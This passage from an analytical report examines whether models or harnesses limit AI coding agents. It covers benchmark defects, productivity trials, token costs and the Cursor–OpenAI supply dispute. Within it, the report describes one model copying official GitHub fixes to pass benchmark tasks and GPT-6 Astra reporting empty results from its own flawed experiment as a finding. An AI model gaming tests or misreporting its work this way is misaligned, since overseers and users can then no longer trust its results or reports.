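| Tests require something the instruction never mentions | 141 | A correct solution fails |
| Tests too weak | 34 | A wrong solution passes |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task becomes easier |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | A correct solution fails |
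| Other | 21 | Varies |

Some defects made tasks easier, and many of the grading repairs only narrowed which tests ran, to avoid crashes and timeouts. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models had solved 480 tasks they seemed to fail. But some failures clearly came from the grading. In 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The old grading program couldn't install its tests over that edit, so it failed the run whether or not the code worked.

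Some apparent successes were false too. With open internet access, one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Missing requirements matter most to the question of whether the model or the product is the bottleneck. SWE-Bench Pro gives detailed requirements, but about a fifth of its tasks (141 of 731) left out something the tests checked, often an exact value, a name or the order of items. A human reviewer might not care about some of these details, but an ordinary request to a coding tool usually leaves out far more.

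### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Results look very different when the work is less fully specified. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. No model did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch had run a similar test with earlier models in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment design. Each model got roughly the context a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

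Epoch graded the October work against the requirements it would apply to a human employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. It adds that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also be harder to meet. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

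In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This weakens the premise that the best models are now interchangeable, unless different harnesses caused the gap. Two Claude models performed as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A better harness could fix some of the failures. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. A harness could flag empty answers and require the agent to explain them before it writes a report. That rule would catch this mistake but not a different misreading of a flawed experiment, because the agent already had evidence that something was wrong and misinterpreted it.

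In November, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts. A harness can require several drafts, but something must then choose the best one. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a reviewer built on the same model might approve the wrong draft. In addition, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These failures look even more like limits of the model, because extra tools or files seem unlikely to fix them.

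Epoch is a research group, and most of these tasks are not programming. In October, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis, so the results probably make coding tools look worse than they are. The results are more relevant to the parts of a programmer's job that involve deciding what to build or judging whether an experiment worked.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's own estimates of how often agents finish research tasks at OpenAI without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI can adapt both the model and the harness,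 yet by these estimates people still had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks.

AI coding tools also have plenty of room to improve on harder benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers software engineering and ten other fields, including chip design and law, and the best model scores 12%. But neither a low score nor a failed task at work shows whether the model or its harness fell short.

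### Supply the missing information and run it again

A team can often narrow down the cause of a failure by supplying the missing information by hand and rerunning the agent with the same model, harness and starting code. If the agent now succeeds, the product was probably the limit, because it hadn't provided information the model could use. If the agent still fails, the model may be the limit.

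The added information has to be a fact about the task, not the solution. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro used a similar rule. They required each instruction to state any behavior that the tests check, but not how the official fix implements it. One faulty instruction told the agent to change the error handling around a function named `aes256Decrypt`. The repaired version describes only which errors the application should report. If an agent succeeds only when the instruction identifies the code to change, a person has done part of the model's work.

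One successful rerun is not enough to show that adding a missing fact helped, because agents often succeed on a second try with nothing changed, as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's tests. A team should run both the original request and the improved one several times. Suppose the agent succeeds in one of five runs without the fact and in all five with it. If the fact made no difference, the six successes would favor the improved request this strongly only about 2% of the time (5/210). If the agent instead succeeded twice without the fact and four times with it, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 26% of the time (55/210), so the team would need more runs.

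In one task from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the instruction left out a fact the agent needed. The agent had to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the answer "Sample" for an application in a folder called `Sample.app` whose name the scanner couldn't read. The instruction never said to remove ".app", so some agents reasonably reported "Sample.app" and failed. No system solved the task. After the engineers added the rule about the extension and clarified what to do with unreadable fields, all five systems they ran solved it.

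The models could write the code, but they didn't have the rule. The person who wrote the request had left it out, and it wasn't in the existing project either, so a better search tool wouldn't have helped. If the rule had been in a company document that the agent couldn't open, the same result would have suggested a problem with the product. A tool could also have asked the user what to do when a name was unreadable, so better product design can sometimes make up for an incomplete request.

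One of Epoch's design tasks shows the opposite result. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The model already had the relevant information, so the model is the more likely limit. To be more certain, Epoch could add a short written style guide, repeat the task several times, and try the model in another harness. Testing still can't rule out that an untried harness would produce a better chart.

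The same reasoning applies to code. The agent in Khatri's test chose the wrong design for renewing a login token even though the request already contained the important fact, so repeating it would probably not have helped.

Sometimes an agent fails because it never opens the project file that contains a fact it needs. Supplying the fact by hand would fix the failure, but either the model or the harness around it could be responsible, because in agentic search the model decides where to look. A team can then run a stronger model in the same harness without supplying the fact. If that model finds the file, either a better model or better search tools would fix the problem.

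### How much time do the tools save?

People can also be the bottleneck, because somebody has to specify the work, review it and merge it. Benchmarks leave out most of the time this takes. The best way to include it is to measure how long developers take to complete tasks with and without AI.

METR's first randomized trial studied experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). That result is now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the harnesses have changed a great deal since then.

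In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR believes the true savings were larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

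Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, so it saves 34 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 7 hours in 70, or 10% instead of 34%.

Working time has also become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and others used several agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", but also calls the trial's method unreliable. METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

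A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

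If both groups used the same harness, this pilot is direct evidence that a better model still saves time when a person is involved. But it tested only one task, and the result was unusually easy to check because anyone can time a script. The gain could be smaller where reviewers have to read the code carefully to tell whether it is correct.

Data from ordinary projects gives a broader but less precise picture. Gorinova and colleagues cite AIDev, a dataset of 456,000 pull requests written by agents in 61,000 repositories. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody must approve before it enters the project. People accepted between 35% and 64% of the agents' pull requests, below the success rates of over 70% that leading agents were then reporting on SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers can also reject working code, for example because their plans changed, so the gap doesn't measure errors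 alone.

Some of the rejected changes probably did contain errors that tests had missed. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found that, of the SWE-bench solutions counted as successful, 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers. They also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the official fix, although a difference is not always a mistake.

More recent figures suggest that output has grown quickly. *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months*, a September 2026 press release from Navigara, which sells performance measurement, scored 137,592 changes to public code from six organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is weak evidence about productivity, because merged code can still contain defects and the score doesn't count the hours people spent reviewing changes. Public code may also differ from the private code that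 these organizations mostly work on.

### Is review a separate bottleneck?

Suppose a person spends *s* minutes describing a change and *r* minutes reviewing each attempt, and the agent produces an acceptable change with probability *p*. If each failed attempt costs the same time again, then on average

human time per accepted change = (*s* + *r*) / *p*

If a developer spends 10 minutes describing a task and 30 minutes reviewing each attempt, and half the attempts succeed, each accepted change takes 80 minutes of human time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would reduce this to about 44 minutes. Halving the review time with the old model would reduce it to 50 minutes, so the better model helps slightly more.

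Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a perfect model would save only about four more minutes, while halving the review time would save about 17. Improving the model can therefore make review the best place to focus effort. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI reached this point when human testing became its bottleneck.

But the calculation assumes that people go on reviewing every change, however good the model becomes. Review is worth the time roughly when

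chance of a serious defect that review would catch × cost of missing it > cost of review

If a review takes half an hour and a missed defect would create ten hours of work, skipping review makes sense once such defects appear in fewer than 5% of changes. If a missed defect would create 1,000 hours of work, the threshold is 0.05%. The same model might be reliable enough to change an internal report without review, but not a payment system.

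On this view, much of the review burden exists because models are not yet reliable enough for the job. Epoch's experience supports this, since its staff handed over some of their work once the model was good enough at it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

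A high average success rate isn't enough, though, if nobody can tell which results are wrong. In office work, stronger models tend to make errors that are harder to notice, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models miss files or return unusable results, which a reviewer notices immediately. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would find only by combining several sources. If coding agents fail in the same way, each remaining error may take longer to find even as errors become rarer.

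A harness can help here by making changes easier to check. Gorinova and colleagues built a system in which some agents write code, others review it, and automatic checks enforce rules about style, test coverage and the links between parts of the program. Dan and colleagues found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a task, with the harness, programming language and run length held constant. Running the tests may not have caused all of that difference, but a harness can easily require it.

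Some human work would remain even with a perfectly reliable model. Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, write that practitioners consistently name the quality of specifications, not the model's ability, as the main bottleneck. This claim rests on practitioners' impressions rather than measurement. Still, when two designs both work, someone has to decide which one the project should keep, and a reviewer often discovers what the request should have said only after seeing the result.

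## What does product engineering change besides accuracy?

Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks but differ in the cost and time per solution, and in how often a run goes wrong and wastes the user's time. These differences can be much larger than the gaps in pass rates.

### Where an agent's bill comes from

Model providers usually charge per token, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. Most of an agent's tokens are input, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. Liu and Han trace cost differences between harnesses to the preamble (the system prompt and tool descriptions at the start of every request), the history the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes.

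Suppose the preamble has *P* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens to the history, and a run takes *n* steps without any shortening. Then

total input = *nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

The preamble in mini-SWE-agent is 829 tokens, and each step added about 648 tokens to the context in Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash. Each step resends the whole context, so at that rate a 50-step run sends about 0.84 million input tokens in total and a 100-step run sends about 3.3 million, nearly four times as many.

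Providers give a large discount on this repetition through prompt caching. If a request begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the processing it has already done, but only up to the first difference between the two. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input and $20 for output. Storing input in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

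If *w* is the price of storing a token and *r* the price of reading one, then

input cost = *w*[*P* + (*n* − 1)*g*] + *r*[(*n* − 1)*P* + *g*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2]

The table applies these prices to a 50-step task. Claude Code starts with a preamble of 16,581 tokens and adds 937 per step, OpenCode starts with 7,025 and adds 681, and mini-SWE-agent starts with 829 and adds 648, as in Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash. The example assumes 15,000 output tokens in every harness, about as many as Claude Opus 5 typically produced per task in Claude Code. It leaves out the task description, which costs less than a cent.

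| Part of the bill | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | $0.25 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| History | $0.45 | $0.33 | $0.31 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.73 | $0.62 |

The longer preamble accounts for 23 cents of the 37-cent cost difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Without caching, the totals would be $8.21, $5.04 and $3.64, so a harness that breaks the cache can cost far more than one with long instructions.

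The actual costs for Opus 5.5 were lower and differed less between harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han paid an average of $0.42 per attempt in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses. One reason may be that Anthropic uses a shorter system prompt for its recent models, while the 16,581-token preamble comes from runs with GLM-5.3-Flash. Opus 5.5 may also have taken more steps or written more text in the other two harnesses.

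### The cheapest harness depends on the model

Liu and Han measured these average costs per attempt, in yuan except for Opus 5.5. Each figure is an average of two runs, except those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5.5, which come from one run.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.64 | 3.67 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
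| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, easier | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. It sent an average of about 75,000 input tokens per step and took 88 steps, compared with 35,000 tokens and 55 steps for OpenCode. Its preamble was longer, it seems to have kept the model's reasoning in the history, and it let the history grow to about 168,000 tokens before shortening it. Claude Code was not detectably more accurate, and each solved task cost 4.28 yuan, compared with 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

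A harness with a short preamble can still be expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, and 104 in Claude Code, and the growing history made mini-SWE-agent the most expensive. Cache discounts also vary by provider. GLM's maker charges 29% of the normal input price for cached tokens, while DeepSeek charges about 3%. When Liu and Han priced each model's tokens at the other company's rates, the cost ranking of the harnesses stayed the same.

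A single default setting can matter as much as all the rest of the harness. With Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code cost $0.73 per attempt on the hard tasks, less than half the current release's average of $1.65. The old release didn't turn on extended reasoning by default, so the model wrote a quarter as much. The model still solved almost as many tasks.

A more efficient harness can also solve more tasks when the user sets a strict token budget. With no output limit, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of the easier tasks in all three harnesses. When Liu and Han counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the pass rate fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. An agent that knew its budget might have worked differently, so these rates are only a rough guide to how the harnesses would do under a real limit.

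### Does one harness use 40 times as many tokens as another?

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger gap. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each on 50 terminal tasks in three open-source harnesses, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. They divided all the tokens in a set of runs, including the failed ones, by the number of tasks solved:

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
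|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points for each model. OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose, but Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated input. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 in OpenCode. In Liu and Han's tests, even mini-SWE-agent's first request, before any history had built up, was nearly twice as long as Goose's average turn.

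Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust because it relies on the totals that Goose reports. However, those totals look wrong. Between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, the ratio is only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax. They also suggest that 40 times the tokens means roughly 40 times the spending, which ignores the discount for cached input.

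Their failure records list 14 of the 100 OpenHands-SDK runs as ending with a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the runs in the other two harnesses. OpenCode timed out 15 times and Goose 10 times. OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. A convincing wrong answer may take longer to deal with than a timeout, because a reviewer first has to notice the error.

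### Speed on rented hardware

The research institute imec, which doesn't sell any of the harnesses it tested, made a similar comparison in September 2026. *Does your harness matter more than your model?* tested Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, each with two open-weight models. imec ran the models on GPUs priced by the hour, so the bill depended on running time, not on a price per token.

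| Harness | Solved, Qwen3.8-27B | GPU cost | Solved, GLM-5.3-Flash | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 | $9 | 33 | $23 |
| Claude Code | 33 | $10 | 32 | $45 |
| Pi | 28 | $10 | 32 | $45 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved as many tasks as the others for half the price. Its agents worked for about 6 minutes per task, compared with 14 in Claude Code, and processed 192 million input tokens instead of 480 million. Each solved task cost about $0.69 in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code. (imec reports $0.35 and $0.70 per resolved task, but these figures match the cost divided by all 64 attempts.) With Qwen, the costs were within about 14% of each other.

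Codex was a poor match for Kimi K2.7 and MiniMax M3 in the Shanghai laboratory's tests. A company can't tell from those results how Codex will perform with GLM, or from imec's results how much it will save with another model.

Two faults had larger effects than the ordinary differences between harnesses. In Pi, one or two agents per experiment got stuck repeating the same text until imec's software stopped them after four hours. imec left those runs out of Pi's figures, so Pi's real costs would be higher. Claude Code version 2.1.233 broke prompt caching, so only 30% of input came from the cache, compared with 97% in a corrected release. At Opus 5.5 prices, a drop that large would raise the input cost of the 50-step Claude Code task from about 70 cents to about $7.

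### When the product alone makes a tool worse

In spring 2026, many Claude Code users complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Willison (2026) points out in *24th April 2026* that the models themselves did not cause the problem.

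The first change traded quality for speed. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and some complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7.

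The second was a bug in a change meant to save time and money. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it discarded reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model lost the record of why it had made earlier edits, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes made some people reach their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

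The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final response. Anthropic tested it for weeks without seeing a problem and introduced it on April 16. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

This is strong evidence that the product can limit results while the model stays the same, but weaker evidence of how much further product engineering could raise them, because the fixes mostly restored quality that users had before. Anthropic also gives only one measurement of the damage, which isn't enough to compare it with the gain from a new model.

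The case also shows why such faults are hard to catch. The reasoning bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and it affected only sessions left idle. Anthropic's internal evaluations didn't at first reproduce the problems users had reported. When Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes, with access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. A better model can therefore help a company avoid releasing faulty changes to its own product.

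### Do buyers switch to cheaper tools?

Cost does influence some buyers' choice of tool, but the best-documented cases involve the price of a subscription or a model, not the efficiency of a harness. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid Cursor about $200,000 a year for 800 licenses. At renewal, after a move to usage-based billing, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the firm negotiated the price down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a fivefold increase, and its chief digital officer said he might not renew because he got "a better deal with Claude Code".

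These customers were reacting to Cursor's prices, which are partly a business decision and don't show how many tokens its harness used. Not all of them were trying to spend less. The consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing the year before.

Constantin also writes that some companies are turning to open-source harnesses that cut coding bills by as much as 97%. The origin of this figure is unclear, and the claim doesn't separate the effect of a new harness from that of a cheaper model. Between harnesses using the same model, Liu and Han measured at most a fourfold difference in cost, a saving of 75%, and imec measured at most a twofold difference, a saving of 50%.

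A cheaper model could account for nearly all of the 97% saving. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Those prices are 96% and 97.5% lower than Opus 5.5's. GLM-5.3-Flash came out after Constantin's article, so it can't be the source of that saving, but it shows that switching to a cheaper model can save that much on its own.

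List prices can still exaggerate what a company saves on finished work. Using the hard tasks from Liu and Han and an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar, each solved task cost roughly:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.53 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.61 | $0.19 |

The harness can determine whether switching to a cheaper model saves money. Moving from Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode would save about 63%, not 96%, and switching models but staying in Claude Code would raise the cost. GLM-5.3-Flash also solved only about half as many tasks as Opus 5.5, so people would have more failures to deal with. The comparison covers 45 difficult tasks, and the savings could be larger on easy ones that both models can solve.

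Companies that report large savings have mostly changed models. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because it was "10x cheaper", its founder told Michigan Public in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). AT&T reported savings of up to 56% on some advanced tasks, including coding, with a 2% loss of quality, after it began using a router, software that sends each request to a suitable model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Its developers kept the leading models for complex work such as writing code and used cheaper ones for tasks such as summarizing it. The lower prices came from the models, but AT&T needed product engineering to decide where it could use them.

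Model makers also cut prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists input and output prices 20% below Fable 5.1's, a saving that requires no work on the harness.

Switching remains limited but is growing. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune, 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI in July paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Cline, which makes an open-source coding harness, says its token use grew 20-fold in four months (Faye, 2026, *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth*). Token use can grow without many new customers, because one customer running long agent sessions can use many tokens.

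Many buyers may not know enough to choose a harness for its efficiency. Hale (2026) writes in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* that companies often can't see what AI coding costs them. Pike adds in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that cloud agents make it easy to start many jobs at once and to overlook wasteful ones. A team could therefore halve the cost of each run and still see its bill rise, if it started more than twice as many runs.

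## Do tool makers need a model of their own?

A tool maker that rents its models often rents them from competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex, and both decide who else may use their newest models, so other tool makers can rent the best model only as long as its supplier is willing.

Cursor is the clearest test of this premise so far. It grew using other companies' models until a model maker bought it. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build on November 30, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

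### From rented models to a $60 billion sale

Cursor's maker, the startup Anysphere, was founded in 2022 and worked with OpenAI almost from the beginning. Cursor later offered models from Anthropic and Google too. In April 2026 it had more than a million daily users and revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). Anysphere also trained its own models, called Composer, and apparently tuned recent versions for the text searches Cursor's agent runs, but it continued to rent the leading models.

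SpaceX already had its own models when it partnered with Cursor, because it had absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok, in February. On April 21 it announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for joint work. The companies planned to build models by combining Cursor's product with SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). On June 16 SpaceX filed to buy Anysphere, Cursor's maker, with its own shares. The two companies worked together on Grok 4.5, which came out in July, and SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14.

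Reports of Cursor's revenue around the time of the filing conflict. Barchart's *SpaceX to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor in $60 Billion Deal* gives an annual rate of about $2.6 billion, while the website Parameter gives $4 billion. SpaceX's accounts provide a firmer figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing a securities filing in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), reports that Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September, which is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. SpaceX paid about 30 times Cursor's annual revenue at the April rate, but only 13 times at the later one.

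### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

On August 28, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

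OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, which helps explain why the notice came so soon. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but it would not supply any new models during that period, including Astra, which it was about to release.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analyst's commentary, connects the dispute to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A popular coding tool collects many outputs from the models it rents, covering debugging, code review and long tasks. If the tool's owner also trains models, it could use those outputs to catch up with the supplier. IDC notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of doing this. IDC also sees a commercial motive for the withdrawal, because developers who want OpenAI's models in a harness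 designed for them would have more reason to choose Codex.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models by entering their own API key, a code that charges usage to their OpenAI account at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). But IDC points out that a key doesn't replace Cursor's own model selection, billing and routing. Several of the editor's most convenient features also work only with models that Cursor supplies, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026).

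The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible. This fits its stated worry about misuse. OpenAI may also have decided that it gains more from selling through a popular tool than from keeping developers away from that tool, since Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the deal expands access to Astra.

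The dispute still seems to have delayed Astra's arrival in Cursor. Endor Labs had tested Astra in Codex by September, so Codex users had it at least two months before the December agreement. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task a model can complete grows by about 50% in two months.

If another supplier has an equally good model, losing one supplier sets a tool maker back much less than falling two months behind all of them. In Endor's September ranking, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code was slightly ahead of Astra in Codex, and Cursor still had access to Anthropic's models.

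### When do suppliers cut off a tool?

In 2025, Anthropic had similarly sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). In both cases, the supplier acted because a competing model maker had bought the tool or seemed about to buy it.

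Both cases show that a supplier can change which models a tool offers, and the supplier also sets the price of a rented model. But neither case shows that an independent tool needs its own model to keep its suppliers. The sale that gave Cursor a sister company with models also put its OpenAI contract at risk.

A sale to a competitor doesn't always end supply either. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceX, and IDC suggests that this supply may be worth more to Anthropic than any protection it would get from restricting Cursor. If so, Cursor kept Claude partly because its new owner provides computing power that Anthropic needs, which a small independent tool maker could not offer.

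Whether a model supplier gains from cutting off a third-party tool depends on where the tool's customers go. Suppose the supplier makes $100 million a year in profit from the tool. After a cutoff, customers worth $30 million keep using the tool with their own API keys, customers worth $40 million move to the supplier's own tool, and the rest switch to another company's models. If customers are 50% more profitable in the supplier's own tool, those who move there bring in $60 million, and the supplier's total falls to $90 million. The cutoff then makes sense only if the supplier expects to lose more than $10 million a year otherwise, through misuse of its outputs or stronger competition from the tool.

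OpenAI may have had little to lose. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic. If revenue followed traffic, that share would be about $230 million a year at Cursor's late-summer revenue rate, and OpenAI would receive only part of it.

The 5% figure does not show how many customers Cursor would have lost. A developer might use an OpenAI model rarely but depend on it for the hardest tasks. Developers who strongly preferred OpenAI's models may also have moved to Codex already. Truell also had a reason to play down the loss, although the figure is consistent with Musk's public reply that he "couldn't care less".

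For most tool makers, building a leading model only to insure against losing a supplier would be a poor investment. Suppose a company with $4.6 billion in revenue has a 10% chance each year of losing a supplier, and the loss would cost it 30% of that year's revenue. The expected cost is about $140 million a year. SpaceX reported capital spending of $18.4 billion, most of it on AI, in its first earnings report as a public company, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That money pays for far more than one coding model, but a tool maker would be competing with companies that spend on this scale.

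Renting models from several suppliers is cheaper protection than building one. A tool maker can also keep an open-weight model in reserve, since no supplier can take back a copy the company has downloaded. The reserve model may be much weaker than the rented ones. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored well below Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Does it help to train the model and harness together?

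Owning a model also lets a company train it in the harness that customers will use. With reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding agents, the process is roughly:

1. Developers put the model in the harness and give it a programming task with an automatic check, such as a set of tests.
2. The model attempts the task several times.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that actions from successful attempts become more likely and actions from failed attempts become less likely.
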